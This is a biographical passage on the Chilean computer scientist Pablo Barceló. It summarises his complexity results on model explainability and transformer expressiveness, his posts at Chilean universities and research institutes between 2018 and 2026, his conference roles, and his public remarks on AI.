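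### Objections

All these results concern the worst case. An NP-complete problem can be easy on nearly every instance that comes up in practice, and networks are not normally trained to encode difficult formulas. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for an analysis of the parameters that make a particular class of models hard to interpret. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) carries out such a parameterized analysis and credits Barceló and colleagues with the idea of measuring explainability by computational complexity.

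The definition also measures how hard it is to compute an explanation rather than to understand it. An algorithm can quickly find the smallest sufficient reason for a perceptron with 10,000 features, but if that reason contains 4,000 of them, it will not help anyone understand the decision. The 2020 paper states that it does not offer the definitive notion of interpretability, since most definitions refer to human judgement, and that its rankings depend on the questions chosen.

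The 2020 approach covers only single decisions, not the overall logic of a model. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends it to that case. Another notion of interpretability concerns a network's internal workings, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) cites work by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham on the complexity of finding circuits inside networks. The 2020 theorems establish a narrower but fairly solid result that, unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can give exact answers to the questions they address for every neural network.

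### Explanation as a database query

Until then, each question about a model's decision had needed its own definition and proof. In *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability*, Arenas, Baez and colleagues (2021) proposed a query language that could express many such questions, and compared their approach to data management. The language, FOIL, is first-order logic over all complete and partial inputs. Its two basic statements are that the model accepts x and that y agrees with everything specified in x. "Could a married person without children get a loan?" and "y is a sufficient reason for x" can both be written as formulas. With 30 features there are 3³⁰ inputs, or about 2 × 10¹⁴, so an algorithm that answers queries must work from the model without listing them all. Some fixed FOIL queries are intractable even for decision trees.

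FOIL can compare sets of features by inclusion but not by size, so it cannot express "smallest sufficient reason", as Arenas, Barceló and colleagues proved in *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (2023, presented at a conference in 2024). They added a comparison of sizes and restricted the use of "for all" and "there exists", so that a program can answer queries with a limited number of calls to a SAT solver, which checks whether a logical formula can be made true. Their implementation answers the queries it supports in seconds on trees with thousands of nodes.

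SHAP scores, a widely used kind of explanation, give each feature a share of the decision. A feature's score is the average change in the expected answer when that feature is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features. If all eight possible applicants are equally likely, Eva's missing job gets −5/24, and her missing house and earlier loan get −2/24 each. The scores add up to −3/8, the difference between her rejection, 0, and the average answer, 3/8. In *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021), Arenas, Barceló, Leopoldo Bertossi and colleagues proved that an algorithm can compute these scores in polynomial time for decision trees and a much larger class of circuits, provided the features are independent. The 2023 journal version added that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can even approximate the scores for formulas that join "and"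 conditions by "or".

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores labelled examples and gives a new input the majority label of the k closest ones. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025), Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues showed that how hard it is to explain its decisions depends on the distance measure. With Euclidean distance and a fixed k, finding the smallest change that reverses a decision takes polynomial time. If the distance is the sum of the differences in each feature, the problem is NP-complete. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard under every distance they studied. But for k = 1, their solvers found explanations in under two minutes on data with hundreds of features and thousands of examples. In one case, changing 13 of 784 pixels turned a handwritten 4 into a 9. These running times, like those for trees, support the objection that problems that are hard in the worst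 case can still be solved quickly on realistic data.

### What a transformer can recognise in one pass

Barceló had already returned to transformers with Alexander Kozachinskiy, of Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA). The earlier theorem that transformers are Turing complete assumes that the network can generate one vector for every step of a computation. An encoder instead passes the string through a fixed number of layers and then accepts or rejects it. In *Logical Languages Accepted by Transformer Encoders with Hard Attention* (2023), Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues asked which sets of strings, or languages, such an encoder can recognise. They presented the paper at ICLR in 2024. Their co-author Anthony Lin had worked with Barceló on path queries in 2012.

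In the simplest version, each position attends to exactly one position, the leftmost of those with the highest score. Other researchers had shown that these encoders recognise only languages in AC⁰, the class of problems that Boolean circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve. Lin and Barceló (2025) outline why in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, a survey for logicians. A position's new vector depends only on its old vector and the one it attends to. For strings of 100 symbols over two letters, there are at most 200 different vectors at the start, 40,000 after one layer and 1.6 billion after two. The numbers grow fast but stay polynomial in the length of the string, so a shallow circuit can handle every case. Such circuits cannot determine whether the number of a's is even, or whether there are more a's than b's, so the encoders cannot either.

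Barceló and colleagues proved that the encoders nevertheless recognise every language that first-order logic can define using the order of the positions and any properties of single positions, such as "x is even" or "x is the last position of the first half". One such language contains the strings made up of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Its formula is true when every position up to and including the last one of the first half has an a and every later position has a b.

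A first-order formula can relate many positions at once, but a transformer stores one vector per position, so a direct translation fails. The proof instead goes through linear temporal logic, which, by a theorem of Hans Kamp, defines the same languages as first-order logic. Each temporal formula is true or false at a single position and can use operators such as "next" and "until". Whether "φ until ψ" holds at a position depends on the first position, from there on, where φ fails or ψ holds, and hard attention can look up that position in one step. The network computes the parts of a formula in turn, much as the graph networks of 2020 did.

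These encoders cannot recognise every language in AC⁰. Some families of shallow circuits accept every string of 0s and 1s with at least two thirds 1s and reject every string with at most one third, but none of these encoders recognises the language of such a family. If a position may instead average over all positions tied for the highest score, the encoder can count. It can then recognise both languages about the number of a's, and any other language over two letters that depends only on how often each letter occurs.

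*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) studies hard-attention transformers in which each position attends only to earlier ones. Without positional encodings, these transformers recognise exactly the languages that first-order logic can define using only the order of positions.

It is less clear how far these results apply to real language models, which use softmax attention, the standard form of soft attention. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note that softmax is the only standard variant in wide use. They also report that it can simulate most forms of hard attention, given suitable positional encodings or other devices. The constructions are therefore more informative about real models than the impossibility results, which do not carry over automatically. Lin and Barceló suggest that a model that gives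 every position equal weight approximates softmax better, and they treat what a transformer can express separately from what it can learn.

### How many reasoning steps a function needs

In chain of thought, a language model generates intermediate steps and adds them to its input before it answers. In *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* (2025), Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer determined exactly how many of these steps a very small transformer needs.

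Their theorem concerns decoders with one layer and one hard-attention head, whose steps are vectors rather than words. For every function f on inputs of a fixed length, the minimum number of steps such a decoder needs to compute f equals the rank of f.

Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and David Haussler had introduced rank to study which functions an algorithm can learn efficiently. In a decision tree, a final answer has rank 0. If a test's two branches have different ranks, the test gets the higher rank. If they have the same rank, the test gets that rank plus one. The rank of a function is the lowest rank of any tree that computes it. In the bank's tree, the last test has rank 1 because it leads to two final answers. The other two tests each have a branch of rank 0 and one of rank 1, so they also have rank 1, and a single step is enough.

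The decoder can do this in one step by giving "no job" the highest attention score, followed by "house" and "earlier loan", with everything else lower. The head selects the highest-scoring item present. If that is "no job", the answer is to reject. If it is "house" or "earlier loan", the applicant must have a job, so the answer is to accept. Otherwise the applicant has only a job, and the answer is to reject. Each further step can use a new order of scores that depends on what the head found before. Rank, defined slightly more generally, is the number of such look-ups a function requires.

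The function that checks whether a string of n symbols has an even number of 1s is at the other extreme. A tree for it must test every symbol on every path, so the two branches of each test always have equal rank, and the function has rank n.

Barceló and colleagues worked out two other cases. In the first, the input is a list of n numbers, each pointing to a place in the list, and the task is to start at place 1 and follow t pointers. In the list 3, 1, 4, 2, three pointers lead from place 1 to 3, then 4, then 2. The decoder can do this in t steps by following one pointer per step, and it cannot use fewer if n is greater than 2t. In the proof, an adversary fixes each entry only when the decoder looks it up, and always points to a number that has not come up yet, so the destination is still undetermined after t − 1 look-ups. The second task, finding the position of the k-th 1 in a string of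 length n, takes exactly k steps if n is at least k² + k.

Transformers used in practice have several heads per layer. With H heads, the number of steps can fall by a factor of at most H, and for these two tasks it does not fall once the input is long enough.

The lower bounds are strong in one respect, because they hold for vectors of any length and numbers of any precision. The matching constructions rely on having no such limits. For strings of 100 bits and a function of rank 3, the general construction needs vectors with about eight million entries, although following pointers needs only six entries. The theorem also allows a different decoder for each input length.

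The main restriction is the single layer, since deployed models have many and might need fewer steps. The lack of a softmax result matters less for the pointer task, because Binghui Peng and colleagues had already shown that a single softmax layer also needs a number of steps proportional to t, though their bound depends on the size and precision of the network. For the even-or-odd question, *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (Hsu, 2026) builds on a later result by Kozachinskiy and colleagues about a single self-attention layer. If a rational function turns the layer's output into the answer, the number of heads multiplied by the degree of that function must grow in proportion to the length of the input.

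## Posts in Chilean universities and research institutes, 2018 to 2026

Barceló also held administrative posts while he worked on these theorems. From 2018 he was second in charge of a national institute for data research, and from 2019 until about 2025 he directed an institute at PUC. In October 2025 he took charge of the university's new office for artificial intelligence, but he had probably left it by May 2026.

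### A national institute for data

The Chilean state's Millennium programme funds the Millennium Institute for Foundational Research on Data (IMFD), which brings together computer scientists, mathematicians, statisticians, political scientists and communications researchers from several universities. According to an article from the Universidad de Chile, the institute's goal is frontier research in data science, covering data from their origins onwards.

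Barceló was still a professor at the Universidad de Chile when he became the institute's alternate director in 2018. ANID also lists him on an earlier, smaller Millennium grant for a Center for Semantic Web Research. Its register has four other projects under his name, all on query languages or query optimisation, and none of the six titles mentions neural networks.

In the article on the institute's goals, Barceló justified the institute by pointing to the growth of data. He cited an estimate that the "digital universe", all the data that society creates and copies, would grow from 4.4 zettabytes in 2013 to 44 zettabytes (44 trillion gigabytes) in 2020. He added that it at least doubles every two years, which is close to the doubling time of about 25 months that the estimate implies.

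He also told the Universidad de Chile that its mix of disciplines let the institute approach problems in a "truly transdisciplinary" way. The phrase fits the institute better than his own theorems, which he proved with computer scientists and mathematicians. The IMFD contributed to that work through Mikaël Monet, his co-author on graph neural networks.

Around May 2023, the website of his institute at PUC, IMC UC, described him as the IMFD's "subdirector", or deputy director. This is probably the same position under another name. By October 2025 it described him only as an IMFD researcher, so he may have stepped down as deputy director by then.

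### Director of the IMC

The Institute for Mathematical and Computational Engineering (IMC) belongs to both the mathematics and the engineering faculties at PUC. In early 2019 it advertised on the IMC UC website for a director from outside, offering a full-time post as associate or full professor with an expected term as director of at least five years. Barceló moved to PUC that year. A 2019 news item on the same website describes an academic who specialises in data management and logic and is about to take on a "new challenge". The summary doesn't name him, but the description fits Barceló.

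Much of the institute's subject matter was far from Barceló's own. In January 2019 it held a workshop on inverse problems, with applications in astronomy, medicine, geophysics and mining. In these problems, researchers use indirect measurements to reconstruct something they cannot observe directly, as a medical scanner does with the inside of the body. In May 2023, when Barceló was director, it held a seminar on how very cold liquids evaporate in storage tanks. The institute also looked to Stanford's institute for computational and mathematical engineering as a model, and in November 2022 it invited that institute's director, Gianluca Iaccarino, to explain what his institute does.

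PUC also created a professional degree in mathematical and computational engineering in 2019. Barceló arrived at about that time, so it is not clear how much he was involved.

By late 2025 IMC UC was advertising up to two professorships, shared with the mathematics faculty, in a field closer to Barceló's: the mathematical, statistical and computational aspects of AI and machine learning. He had probably stepped down as the institute's director by then, so the advertisement is weak evidence of his influence.

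It is uncertain when his term ended. He was still director in June 2024, by which time he had served the five years stated in the advertisement. Rotman introduced him as the institute's director on *No tan Humanos*, a Chilean podcast about AI, on 26 August 2025. When the institute announced his next appointment that October, it described him only as an academic of the IMC. His term therefore most likely ended between those two months, after about six years. It could have ended somewhat earlier if the podcast was recorded well before its release or the host used an old title.

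IMC UC's *Open positions at the Institute for Mathematical and Computational Engineering* lists Jorge Vera, a professor of industrial engineering, as acting director. The notice is undated, so Vera may have served before Barceló arrived or after he left.

### Principal investigator at CENIA

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) also depends on public money, from a programme for long-term research centres. Besides its research, it led the work on the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index, which compares the state of AI across the region. According to CENIA, its director is Álvaro Soto and its deputy director is Marcela Peña. Barceló is one of its many principal investigators, as is Alexander Kozachinskiy, his co-author on transformers and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

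He works on neurosymbolic AI at Cenia. While he was director of the IMC, Cenia described him as one of the researchers in charge of that area. Neurosymbolic research tries to combine neural networks with symbolic systems, which use explicit rules that people can read and check. The aim is a single system that can learn from data and use or produce rules. This work is closely related to Barceló's 2020 paper on graph neural networks, which turned formulas into weights and left the reverse conversion for later work.

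### Conferences

Barceló chaired the programme committees of the International Conference on Database Theory (ICDT) in Lisbon in March 2019 and the Symposium on Principles of Database Systems (PODS) in Philadelphia in 2022. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, and these committees select the papers. PODS is the theoretical half of a joint meeting with SIGMOD, one of the main conferences on data management.

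He told IMC UC that as chair of PODS he wanted "to open spaces" linking the foundations of databases with other communities. His invited talks are the best evidence that he pursued this himself:

- In 2019 he spoke about recovering queries from examples at a workshop on description logics, the family of languages behind web ontologies.
- In 2021 he told a joint audience of database practitioners and theorists how questions about machine-learning models relate to problems in data management.
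- In 2024 he gave one keynote on graph neural networks at a Latin American symposium on theoretical computer science and another, at a European logic conference, on what logic can do for machine learning.

He also accepted an invitation to "When deep learning meets logic", an online workshop sponsored by Samsung. It is harder to tell how much the PODS programme changed while he was in charge.

In June 2024 SIGMOD and PODS met in Santiago, their first meeting in Latin America. Barceló and Nayat Sánchez-Pi were the general chairs, responsible for the event as a whole but not for selecting the papers. Barceló had earlier been general chair of the Alberto Mendelzon Workshop, a smaller regional conference on data management, in Arequipa in 2009 and in Lima in 2015, and its programme chair in Santiago in 2011. He also helped to organise a logic workshop in Valparaíso in 2014.

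### The university's AI office

Juan Carlos de la Llera became president of PUC in March 2025 and created a vice-presidency for digital intelligence, which El Mercurio (2025) called the first of its kind in Chile. The office runs the university's information systems, networks and cybersecurity, and proposes policies on digital skills and ethics. Its head is Paula Aguirre, who trained in mechanical engineering and astrophysics. UC Chile's *Paula Aguirre Aparicio* lists her as an assistant professor at the IMC and a principal investigator at CENIA, so she and Barceló already belonged to the same two institutions.

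In October 2025 IMC UC announced that Barceló would direct the AI unit of UC Chile's Office of the Vice President for Digital Intelligence. The office says the unit coordinates the "responsible integration" of AI into university life. The unit builds AI tools for the university and gives students and staff a place to discuss the technology critically. This work differs from his research, which concerns what neural networks can compute.

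He seems to have held the post for about seven months at most. UC Chile's AI office listed Marcelo Arenas, his co-author since Toronto, as its director in May 2026 and again in November. Aguirre's profile on the university's website still named Barceló as director in July, probably because nobody had updated it. The university does not appear to have announced when or why Barceló left.

The office's most visible project of 2026 is the Nodo IA, a hub that offers workshops, resources and a community to students, academics and other staff. El Mercurio (2026) identified Martín Cáceres as the hub's director in May, at a discussion of how industry and universities could work together on AI.

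The hub officially opened on 22 June with a talk by Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan priest who advises the Pope on the ethics of AI. *Quienes controlen la inteligencia artificial controlan muchas cosas en nuestras vidas* (García, 2026) reported his warnings that whoever controls AI will be able to control much of people's lives, and that the machines need a great deal of energy. Barceló may have helped plan the hub during his months in the office, but Arenas was probably in charge by the launch.

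The vice-presidency also has a project, AyudantIA, that gives students virtual tutors. According to UC Chile, these are chatbots that professors adapt to their own courses. Nothing connects the project to Barceló in particular.

### Public statements on AI

Barceló has spoken in public about AI much less than he has published on it. In an early interview with the newspaper El Mercurio, which Cenia summarised without giving a date, he discussed search engines. He said that a search engine of the time interpreted the words of a query "syntactically", by their form, and not by what the person meant. He expected that a future engine could interpret that meaning with MUM, a Google model that combines information from different kinds of sources and is meant to make searching more like a conversation.

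In the same interview, his CENIA colleague Felipe Bravo was more positive about existing search engines. Bravo explained that older engines reduced "Chilean visa for the United States" to its keywords and ignored the small words that show who is travelling where. Neural networks had begun to take every word into account. The two researchers agreed on how search was changing but differed on how much of the change had already happened.

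The August 2025 podcast lasts about an hour and covers many more topics, and Rotman published a summary of them. Barceló explained that the transformer changed language processing because attention can connect distant words directly and a computer can process the words of a text in parallel. He also described the proof that transformers are Turing complete. Another theme was how often the field's pioneers had failed to foresee the effects of their own theoretical advances.

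On risks, the two discussed AI's influence on politics, fake news, copyright, and growing uncertainty about the direction of society. They also discussed whether AI could be conscious, improve itself or make scientific discoveries on its own. These topics come from the host's headings, which don't include Barceló's positions. He is not known to have commented publicly on catastrophic risks from AI or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, or to have proposed any particular regulation.

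His interest in explanation is clearer. According to Rotman's summary, interpretability is crucial where people use machine-learning models for critical decisions, which is also the motivation for much of Barceló's research since 2020. The summary also reports that he was intrigued by the limits of current language models and raised the possibility that they will have to be combined with symbolic AI to become deeper, more efficient and easier to explain. Combining the two is the aim of his research line at CENIA, so he has a professional stake in this view.
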